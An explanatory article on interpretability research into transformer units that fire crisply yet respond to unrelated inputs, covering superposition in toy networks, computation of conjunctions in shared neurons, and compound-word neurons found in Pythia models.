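# Transformer units that fire decisively but mean different things on different inputs

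## How a unit can fire clearly and still have several meanings

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It contains many thousands of small components, each of which produces one number for every piece of text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A component "fires" when its number is far from zero. Many components fire for one kind of thing, such as French text or the names of cities. Others are also clearly on or off for any given input, but the inputs that switch them on seem unrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls the best-known case, a single neuron in an image model (not a transformer) that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

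Someone who sees only that neuron's activation can tell that the picture contains a cat or a car, but has to see the picture to know which. Language models contain similar units, and the surrounding text shows which meaning applies.

### What a unit reads and what it writes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published a series of papers in 2026 on making transformers readable. In one of them, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), he works mainly with a small model of standard design, with twelve layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each token. After the last layer, the model scores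 every entry in its vocabulary by how well the final vector lines up with that entry's own direction. The high-scoring entries are its guesses for the next token.

In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then the feed-forward block processes each token separately.

A feed-forward neuron starts by comparing the residual stream with a read vector of its own. The comparison is a dot product, which comes out large when the two vectors point the same way. An activation function then reshapes the result. With GELU, a common choice, large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out close to zero. Finally the neuron multiplies its write vector by this number and adds the product to the residual stream. With z for the stream (rescaled to a standard size), w for the read vector, c for the write vector and φ for the activation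 function:

activation: a = φ(w · z)

write: a × c

Oskin's baseline model has 3,072 of these neurons in each layer, or 36,864 in all. Training sets w and c, which then stay the same for every input. Whatever makes a neuron fire, it adds the same vector to the stream, multiplied by a number that can change from token to token and, in some models, can also change sign.

An attention block contains several heads (twelve in the baseline). Each head gives the current token and every earlier one a weight, which sets how much the head draws from that token. It draws a short vector of values from each token, 64 numbers in a model of this size, and each of the 64 is an attention unit called a value channel. Like a neuron, a channel has a read vector, so its number at a token depends on what the residual stream holds there. The head averages the channel's numbers across tokens, using the weights,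 and multiplies the channel's write vector by the average. Oskin counts neurons and value channels in the same way because each multiplies one write vector by one number. Unlike a neuron, a value channel can fire at one token and have its effect at a later one.

"Unit" covers both, as well as the entries of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call those entries features, but "feature" on its own means a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is French".

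### Crisp, contextual, monosemantic, nameable

An ordinary neuron's activation has no upper limit, so there is no fixed scale for calling the neuron clearly on or off. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) creates one by passing each value channel through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value is crisp if it lies within 0.1 of either end, and a channel is crisp if more than half of its values on held-out text are crisp. Oskin also requires the channel to be contextual, meaning that its value varies with the input, and sets the minimum variance across tokens at 0.003. This is low enough to include channels that rarely turn on. For example, a channel that is fully on for one token in a hundred and fully off for the rest has a variance of about 0.0099.

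Ordinary neurons can be called crisp only loosely, though the description may still be reasonable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model that routes each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those blocks, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9 percent. A neuron in that model can therefore be off most of the time with little effect on the loss. Other models seem to need more of their neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 percent rise across 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons on each token, and the largest still needed 21.5 percent.

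Crispness describes how a unit fires, which is separate from what it fires on. A unit is called monosemantic if it responds to one coherent kind of input wherever it fires, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly this distinction and links polysemantic neurons to the leading explanation for them, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Cammarata thinks this explanation rests on a misreading of the early evidence. The definition should leave out the cause, so that people can agree that a unit is polysemantic and still argue about why.

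The definition depends on the words "coherent" and "unrelated", and both are judgement calls. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept. For example, one of Oskin's value channels fires most strongly on "Health", "military", "generals" and "philosophy". Oskin reads it as a detector of domains or topics, but a stricter reader could fairly say it has two or three meanings.

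Whether a unit is nameable depends on the vector it writes, not on how it fires. To test this, researchers score the write vector against the vocabulary, just as the model scores its final residual stream, and look at the top-scoring words. If those words form a recognisable group (most, greatest, biggest, best), the unit is nameable, or "decodable" in Oskin's terminology. In the middle layers the raw scores tend to look like noise because the residual stream there holds its content in rotated coordinates, so researchers often train a correction for each layer before interpreting the scores.

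These properties don't always occur together. In the simplest case, a unit is crisp but its value never changes. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a model with a penalty on every value that strayed from 0 or 1. The penalty applied to operands, the quantities that a unit combines, such as A and B in a unit that computes "A and B". The easiest way to satisfy the penalty is for an operand to stay near 0 or near 1 whatever the text is, and most of the feed-forward operands did this. An operand that stays at 0.99 on every token passes any test of crispness but carries no information. Only 2 percent of the feed-forward operands were both crisp and contextual.

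A crisp unit can be active and still polysemantic. One value channel in the seventh layer of an Oskin model has "regardless", "going", "the" and "not" among its strongest tokens, which have no obvious common theme. In the same layer of a sister model, another channel fires on "body", "mind", "love", "point" and "idea", which are at least recognisable as roughly a set of abstract nouns. Both channels passed the same tests for being crisp and contextual. Oskin estimates that about half of the channels that pass are cleanly interpretable.

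Some detectors have one coherent job but no name. The clearest one that Oskin found responds to the boundaries of clauses and sentences, such as "But", "If", "When" and the punctuation around reported speech. A linguist could say what it does, but its write spreads so evenly over the vocabulary that no words stand out. It is an imperfect example, because this detector is a pattern across 21 units and no single one of them reproduces it. But single units raise the same difficulty. In the paper's most readable model, 78 percent of the feed-forward operands were crisp and contextual, while raw vocabulary scores gave a nameable category for only 38.7 percent. Also allowing a trained correction raised that to 65.3 percent. Oskin sums this up as a model that detects more cleanly than it names. "Cleanly" here means crisp and contextual, not having one meaning, so some of the nameless units may well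 be polysemantic too.

A neuron can also have a consistent effect on the output when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, that fires for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, its write promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper in the first and John the evangelist in the second.

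### The phenomenon, stated exactly

The inputs on which a unit fires can be sorted into unrelated groups, each made up of inputs that have something in common. If two or more groups each account for a sizeable share of the firings, the unit is polysemantic over the whole body of text. On any single input, though, usually only one group is present, and that group is the unit's local meaning there. A reader can usually tell which group it is from the context, but not from the firing alone.

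A unit usually has a single meaning on a given token, but this is an empirical claim that could be false. If a unit's unrelated triggers often occurred on the same token, the unit would have no single meaning there. There is some evidence that this is rare. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their result concerns what neurons add to the residual stream and doesn't directly measure how often unrelated triggers coincide, but it is what one would expect if they seldom did.

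An invented unit shows how much the context is worth. Suppose that half of its firings fall on clauses in legal contracts, 30 percent on quantities in recipes, and 20 percent on the names of guitar chords. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty is the sum of −p log₂ p over the groups:

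0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

Three equally common groups would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three groups, so an observer who sees this unit fire is nearly as unsure as possible about which group the input belongs to. If the firings had split 97, 2 and 1 percent, the figure would be about 0.22 bits, and always guessing the main group would be right 97 percent of the time. Many real neurons may be closer to this second case. Tigges and colleagues report that most of the neurons they studied have either one kind of role or one that overwhelmingly dominates, and inneratom-ai cites Cammarata's figure that about 90 percent have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Tigges and colleagues measure dominance by causal effect, not by how often the neuron fires, so their result doesn't translate directly into bits. They also say that some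 neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Now suppose the observer knows the topic of the text. If contract clauses appear only in legal documents, recipe quantities only in cookery and chord names only in writing about music, the topic identifies the group and the uncertainty falls from 1.49 bits to zero. Real text is less tidy, so suppose instead that the topic points to the right group 98 percent of the time, with the other 2 percent split evenly between the two wrong groups. About 0.16 bits then remain, roughly a ninth of the original uncertainty.

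Coarser context helps less. An observer who knows only whether the text is legal can pick out the contract clauses but can't separate recipes from chords, which together make up the other half of the firings. This removes exactly one bit of uncertainty and leaves 0.49. How much context helps depends on whether the unit's meanings occur in different kinds of text. If they all occurred in cookery, knowing the topic wouldn't help the observer tell them apart.

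Context matters more when a unit is crisp, even though people want crisp units because they are easier to read. A softer unit might reach 0.9 on contracts and only 0.5 on recipes, so its activation would hint at which group the input belongs to, whereas a crisp unit's activation is close to 1 for every group it fires on.

The unit adds the same write vector for a contract, a recipe or a chord, so later layers, like the observer, can't distinguish the three from that vector alone. But the residual stream usually carries other information as well, including what the text is about. A later neuron whose read vector lines up partly with this write vector and partly with a "legal text" direction can activate for contracts and stay inactive for the rest. The network can therefore use a unit with several meanings, even if a list of the tokens that activate it most strongly looks like nonsense.

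### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "crisp-but-globally-polysemantic units whose meaning is local to an input" comes from a background passage on superposition in a July 2026 paper by Oskin. The passage does not formally define the phrase, but credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper on superposition in small trained networks. In another July 2026 paper, Oskin traces the "local" part to the polytope lens, which Black and colleagues proposed in 2022. On their account, a direction in a network can have several meanings across a whole dataset but only one within each region of activation space.

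Oskin needed the phrase because each unit in these models carries out a stated logical operation on two operands, such as "A and B". With an ordinary neuron, an interpreter has to discover both the inputs and how the neuron combines them. When the designer has chosen the operation, only the inputs remain to be discovered. Oskin argues that superposition then governs "only whether the operands are monosemantic, a strictly smaller problem".

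Knowing the operation makes the problem smaller by removing one unknown, but the remaining one isn't necessarily small. If A responds to three unrelated kinds of input and B to another three, a unit that computes "A and B" could fire on as many as nine combinations, and knowing that the operation is "and" wouldn't help anyone tell which. A month before Oskin claimed the problem was smaller, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) had described the operands of such units as polysemantic directions themselves, apart from a small subset that could be read directly.

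## Small trained networks that store several features in one unit

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to prove that any one of its units represents several. Small experimental networks avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained many such networks, and most later theory of superposition builds on their work.

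### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The basic network takes in a list of n numbers and compresses it to m numbers, where m is smaller than n. Training then pushes it to rebuild the original list. Each number in the list is one feature, which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With W for a matrix of trained weights and b for a list of trained offsets:

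hidden layer: h = Wx

output: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Column i of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature i, and Wᵀ reads the feature back along the same direction. The loss is the squared error, with each feature's part multiplied by an importance I that the experimenter chooses:

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

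A network that stores more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions. Reading one feature then picks up part of another, which researchers call interference. Without the ReLU, interference always raises the loss more than storing the extra features lowers it, so a linear network keeps only the most important features, one per dimension. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept only the top five. As the features became rarer, the network stored more than five in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

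*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case that shows why rarity matters, in which two features share a single hidden number. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). One option is to store the first feature and always predict that the second is absent, which gives an average squared error of p. The other is to store the first as +1 and the second as −1. When only one is present, the sign of the hidden number identifies it and the output is exactly right. When both are present, they cancel and the output is zero for both. This happens with probability p² and makes the output wrong for two features, so the average error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 1 percent, its error is 0.0002, against 0.01 for dropping a feature. A purely linear readout can't benefit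 from rarity in this way, and leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the two-feature problem across many combinations of rarity and importance. Each network left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. They call the switch between these outcomes a phase change because the boundaries were sharp. The loss of each arrangement varies smoothly, but the best arrangement changes abruptly where two loss curves cross. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated the experiment, exactly solved a version without the offset b and found a fourth outcome. When both features are common and important, the two can end up with nearly the same weight, about 0.71, and the network mixes them up.

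Larger networks produced surprisingly regular arrangements. To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues calculated its share of a dimension:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features stored in opposite directions score ½ each. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few fractions, each matching a shape: ¾ for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), ⅔ for a triangle, ⅖ for a pentagon and ⅜ for a square antiprism, which has eight corners. In the triangle, a single feature at strength 1 gives readings of 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. But if all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the hidden layer is the same as if there were no input.

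Elhage and colleagues suspect that the shapes are partly a quirk of their set-up. The broader trade-off seems more robust, since several groups have replicated it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks drop some features altogether, even when all are equally important, and that the number they keep rises continuously with width until they keep every feature.

### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

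Overlapping directions don't make any particular unit polysemantic. The hidden layer of the basic network is linear, so one can rotate it and undo the rotation at the output without changing the network's behavior. If O is a rotation, (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. A hidden unit might respond to one feature before the rotation and six after it, so whether it is polysemantic depends on the rotation chosen. The residual stream of a transformer can be rotated in the same way, and so can the value channels inside an ordinary attention head. Feed-forward neurons can't be rotated freely, because the activation function acts on each one separately. The sigmoid that Oskin adds to each value channel has the same effect.

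To study neurons, then, Elhage and colleagues had to put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The experiment used ten features and five neurons, and each network presented is the one with the lowest loss among 1,000 trained copies. With common features, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and at some sparsity levels both kinds of neuron appeared in the same network. One weakness, noted in the paper, is that copying a list doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, so training tends to bypass it. For example, if the hidden neurons have offsets, training makes the offsets large enough to keep the neurons positive, where the ReLU has no effect.

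Their next task does need the ReLU. Inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output their absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons are enough for one feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. They then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each neuron again served a single feature when the features were common, but when they were rare, neurons served several and the network still computed useful approximations. This is better evidence about feed-forward neurons than the copying task, because the shared neurons do some of the computing.

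At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and a few with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while its weaker ones come from a mixture, so the size of an activation helps indicate what it means.

In one of these networks, a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to the outputs for A and B with weights ½ and 2 (idealised figures). When A is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but also a false 4 to B's. When B is −1, the neuron's value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and a false ¼ to A's. Almost all the interference is therefore A's effect on B's output. A second neuron pushes B's output far below zero whenever A would have raised it, and the final ReLU sets the result to zero.

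### How often only one of the features is present

Suppose that ten features share a unit, that each is present on a fraction p of inputs independently of the others, and that the unit fires whenever at least one is present. The share of firings with exactly one feature present is

10p(1 − p)⁹ / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

For p = 1 percent, exactly one feature is present in 0.0914 / 0.0956, or about 96 percent, of firings. A unit with ten unrelated meanings would then have a single meaning on nearly every input where it fires, because the features are rare. The share falls to about 59 percent for p = 10 percent. It also falls as features are added, to 58 percent with 100 features at 1 percent each.

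The assumption most likely to fail in real text is that the features occur independently. Suppose all ten features are about cookery, which makes up a tenth of the inputs, and each is present in a tenth of the cookery inputs. Each is still present in 1 percent of inputs overall. But the unit now fires only on cookery, where the features overlap more often, so the share of firings with exactly one feature present is 59 percent instead of 96. If the features never occur together, it is 100 percent. The example also assumes that every feature pushes the unit in the same direction. If two push in opposite directions, they can cancel, and then the unit doesn't fire on inputs that contain both.

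Whether a shared unit can be read locally therefore depends on which features share it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with features that always occurred together and features that never did. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposing directions, where they interfere. Features that occurred together got nearly perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room they ended up side by side, and with even less the network merged them into one. This is encouraging for local readings, because training seems to put the most interference between features that seldom occur together. But these experiments used the basic network, with no ReLU on the hidden layer, so they show which features share dimensions but don't directly show which would share a neuron.

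Even when exactly one feature is present, the unit's value isn't enough to identify it, so later layers must rely on other units. Shi and colleagues describe a network that shows this, trained by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in 2026. It has 50 neurons for 100 features. Each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. When the experimenters moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of a second feature, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried.

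A rough calculation shows why a few neurons are enough to identify a feature. Suppose each feature used six neurons picked at random. A feature would then share any one of its neurons with about 12 other features, any two with about 1.2, and any three with about 0.1. So if only one feature is present, three of its neurons would usually identify it, even though each is polysemantic.

### Which features end up sharing

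Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. Their "capacity" is the same quantity as D above. It lies between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. At the best allocation, giving slightly more capacity to any feature with a partial share would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than that amount even as its share approaches 1, and it gets none if even the first small addition would reduce the loss by less. Features share dimensions only when capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase, the best allocation gives each feature either a whole dimension or none.

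They solve this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few squaring neurons. The result depends on the kurtosis k, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If k is 3 or less, nothing shares. Above 3, a feature gets a partial share when its importance v satisfies

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is larger the scarcer capacity is. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes a fixed positive or negative value with equal chance, k is simply 1/p. At p = 10 percent, features share if their importance is between 0.22λ and λ. At 1 percent the range is from 0.02λ to λ. Rare features are thus the likeliest to share in this model, and if they are independent they are also the least likely to coincide.

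The geometry is less general than the budget rule. In Scherlis and colleagues' network, the sharing features form one large block rather than the small polygons that Elhage and colleagues saw.

### Computing "A and B" with shared neurons

A ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two binary inputs A and B, since ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs with one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer are enough when the number of inputs is large and only a few of them are 1 at once.

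In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B gives an estimate of "A and B". When A and B are both present, all of those neurons fire. When only A is present, each fires only if a third input in its subset is also present, which is rare enough to keep the average close to zero. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many inputs are present at once, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. If the inputs arrive in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

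A neuron that reads 20 inputs in this scheme responds to 190 different conjunctions, one for each pair of inputs. If few inputs are present, it will seldom receive more than one of those pairs at a time. Like a unit that stores single features, it is polysemantic and has a local meaning, but its meanings are pairs. Oskin's logical units avoid this kind of sharing because each has only two operands.

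The theorem is about very large networks, and the savings at realistic sizes are unclear. Shi and colleagues put the logarithmic factor alone at about 25 billion for a million inputs, while using one neuron per pair would take about 500 billion neurons. The theorem also divides by the square of the permitted error, so requiring accuracy to within 10 percent could cancel the saving. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that computation is a much tighter constraint than storage for a network of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of conjunctions. A layer of width m can store a number of sparse features that is exponential in m, but such a network can compute only about m²/log m conjunctions.

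It is also unclear when ordinary training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over networks that must apply a ReLU to each of 100 features with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network beat the strategy of handling 50 features and ignoring the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and found that training on squared error produced the 50-feature strategy. The result depends on the loss as well as the shortage of neurons, since they got the shared code described above by changing the loss, for instance to the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes on neglected features much more heavily.

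Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes every pairwise conjunction readable with small error. Reading "A and B" from a layer therefore doesn't show that the network uses the conjunction, or even that training put it there.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

Neurons can share features even when the network has room to give each feature its own neuron, whereas in all of these accounts they share because there isn't enough room. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover 512 features from a 64-number summary. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, yet some were mostly polysemantic and others mostly monosemantic. In one of the mostly monosemantic networks, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron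 that responded to them and essentially nothing else.

The single-feature neurons had negative offsets, which filter out weak interference, so Jermyn and colleagues tried to produce such neurons on purpose by starting training with offsets around −1. The networks then reliably became highly monosemantic with no increase in loss, though about 64 neurons remained very polysemantic. On an absolute-value task, the monosemantic networks had lower loss but were harder to obtain. This approach requires extra neurons and therefore more computation, and a simple attempt to reduce that computation by making the network sparse increased the loss considerably.

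Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that some features come to share a neuron by accident, because of the random initial weights. Each feature starts out best aligned with one neuron, and in a network of m neurons, two given features have the same best neuron with probability 1/m. A penalty on activity then concentrates each feature in its best neuron. If two features share that neuron but have opposite signs there, which happens half the time, the output ReLU keeps them apart and training does not push them into separate neurons. Since n features form about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/4m. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons and 4 in a network of 4,096. The networks they trained followed this formula fairly closely.

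Each training input in that experiment contained a single feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes appeared together, there would be pressure to separate them. The shared neurons also respond positively to one feature and negatively to the other, so each sign would have one meaning if we counted the two signs separately, as Cammarata does.

Neurons may also respond to several features because the features, though perpendicular to each other, lie at an angle to the neurons. If two perpendicular features sit at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there is a dimension for each. Some computations encourage this. For example, a network can multiply x and y using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 and approximating the squares with ReLU neurons. Some neurons would then respond to x + y and look polysemantic to anyone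 who took x and y to be the natural features.

A unit may sometimes seem to have several meanings only because the observer doesn't recognize the single concept it tracks. A unit that tracked the legal concept of consideration, for example, might seem to a lay reader to fire on unrelated things such as promises, payments and peppercorns. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises a related problem, that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because the inputs share a word. Lists of strongly activating examples are also weak evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that such lists look coherent about as often for random directions as for real neurons.

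### Telling the causes apart in real models

The three main explanations for why features share a unit predict different results. If the features are merely out of line with the units, some rotation of the layer gives each feature its own axis. No rotation can do this for superposition with more features than dimensions. If features share units because the layer is too narrow, widening it should remove the sharing once there are somewhat more neurons than features, at least when training finds the right solution. Accidental sharing should shrink slowly, halving each time the width doubles. Retraining from a new random start should also change which features share a unit by accident. Under superposition, the groups should be more stable, as long as some pairs of features occur together much less often than others.

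The most direct evidence for superposition would come from using one decoder to recover more features than the layer has dimensions, and showing that the features' directions overlap. This is easy in a toy network, but in a language model researchers have to discover the features first. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

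*Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders find far more feature directions than a model has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. The arithmetic is right, but the researcher chooses how many directions the autoencoder has, and a direction need not be a feature that the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

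The way loss falls with width also provides indirect evidence. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) derived from a toy model that the loss from crowded directions should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width. Across open language models, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. But the analysis treats each vocabulary entry as a feature and covers only the final layer, which scores those entries, so it provides little evidence about neurons in the middle of the model.

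*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion by measuring how much information the sign of one dimension gives about the sign of another. The figure was 0.043 to 0.071 bits in a toy network with five dimensions, but below 0.006 in real transformers. The paper infers that real transformers don't seem to be short of room in the way the toy is, though it doesn't claim to refute superposition. The comparison may be weaker evidence than it looks, because feature directions in the toy had an average overlap of 0.33, whereas random directions in a 768-dimensional residual stream typically overlap by about 0.04. With so little overlap, any two dimensions could be almost unrelated even if the model stored many more features than it had dimensions.

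*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tries to bring the controlled experiment closer to language by training a conventional layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a layer of 8,192 sparsely active neurons from a transformer trained on ordinary text. The smaller layer's error is only about 8 percent of the variation in the original's output, so one can compare its neurons with the original's known set of sparse neurons. This tests whether compression produces polysemantic neurons, but it can't show that ordinary language models get theirs the same way, because they aren't trained to imitate a wider layer.

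Elhage and colleagues also predicted that there should be less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their feed-forward blocks on each token. Sharing neurons between features helps when every neuron uses computation on every input, whether or not it is needed. In a mixture-of-experts model, extra specialised neurons add less computation, so there is less reason to share. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in one such model have a single or dominant role, which fits the prediction. But nobody seems to have tested it directly, and a proper test would compare a mixture-of-experts model with an otherwise similar model that runs all its neurons on every token.

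## Shared neurons in language models: word pairs and the word "bank"

In a real language model nobody chooses the features, so researchers have to pick a property they can label and look for neurons that track it. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 properties in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text and which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (trained weights). One property was whether a word completes a two-word compound such as "social security". The neurons that track these compounds are still among the clearest polysemantic neurons described in a working language model.

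### Searching for a feature with a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's activations. An ordinary linear probe gives every neuron in a layer a weight, so it can combine thousands of weak signals. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, it is a threshold on a single neuron, and if it predicts well, that neuron tracks the property, at least on the test data. If one neuron predicts poorly but three together predict well, the model may represent the property with several neurons.

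Trying every combination of neurons is impractical because a layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 of them, which form about 92 billion groups of three. The simplest shortcut is to rank neurons by how much their average activation differs between text with the property and text without it, keep the top k, and train the classifier on those.

A probe's precision is the share of its positive predictions that are right, and its recall is the share of the property's occurrences that it detects. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. Averaged over models and properties, probes using the best single neuron had an F1 score of about 0.83, and those using the best eight scored about 0.9. Probes using eight random neurons scored 0.76, so a fairly good score from a handful of neurons is weak evidence that the model uses those neurons for the property.

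A polysemantic neuron should have high recall and low precision, because it fires whenever the property is present and on other things too. A neuron for some broader property would show the same pattern. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, so Gurnee and colleagues had to look at what else those neurons fired on.

### Neurons for two-word compounds

"Social security" means something that neither word means alone, but the model receives it as two tokens and has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such compounds and collected about 168,000 passages of 24 tokens each. A fifth of the passages ended with a compound. The rest ended with a pair that shared only one of its words, such as "national security", so a neuron that simply responded to "security" would be bad at identifying the compound.

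For each compound they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from these near misses. On ordinary text, the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. In a sample of 300 million tokens, one neuron in an early layer of the smallest model fired on "prime factors" and on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations fell on the "he" of German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as *Schönheit* (beauty). Anyone who read only those 20 would take the neuron for a detector of a German word fragment.

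Several of these neurons together can still identify one compound. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from the same layer that fire on "social security" and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

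As a made-up example, suppose three neurons each reach 2 on "social security" and 4 on an unrelated phrase, a different one for each neuron. Each neuron alone responds more strongly to its unrelated phrase, but the sum across all three is 6 for "social security" and only 4 for each unrelated phrase, because the other two neurons add nothing there.

Compounds are unusually well suited to sharing a neuron because only one pair of tokens can end at any given position. If "prime factors" ends there, "social security" doesn't. An appendix to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network has to distinguish it from another that is absent. In simultaneous interference, both are present and the network has to detect both, which is much harder with a GELU neuron. Pairs of tokens can only cause the alternating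 kind. A neuron that responds only to pairs of tokens therefore has exactly one of its meanings present whenever it fires, however common those pairs are. This no longer holds if the neuron also responds to a feature that persists across many tokens, such as the language of the document.

### How strong the evidence from compounds is

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the compounds might merely lie at an angle to the neurons, with no superposition involved. They compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions in a randomly mixed version of that layer. The neurons identified compounds better, so training seems to align something with individual neurons. However, the task was easy because the probe only had to distinguish compounds from near misses, not from every other phrase in the language.

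Superposition also requires more features than dimensions, which Gurnee and colleagues argue for without counting features. A large model can respond sensibly to an enormous number of names, phrases and facts. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and probably recognises more people than that. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many features any one layer of Pythia contains.

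The weights offer some indirect support. To ignore many partial matches and fire only on a good one, a neuron needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers, where a model would need to assemble words from tokens. They accept that something other than superposition could produce the same pattern.

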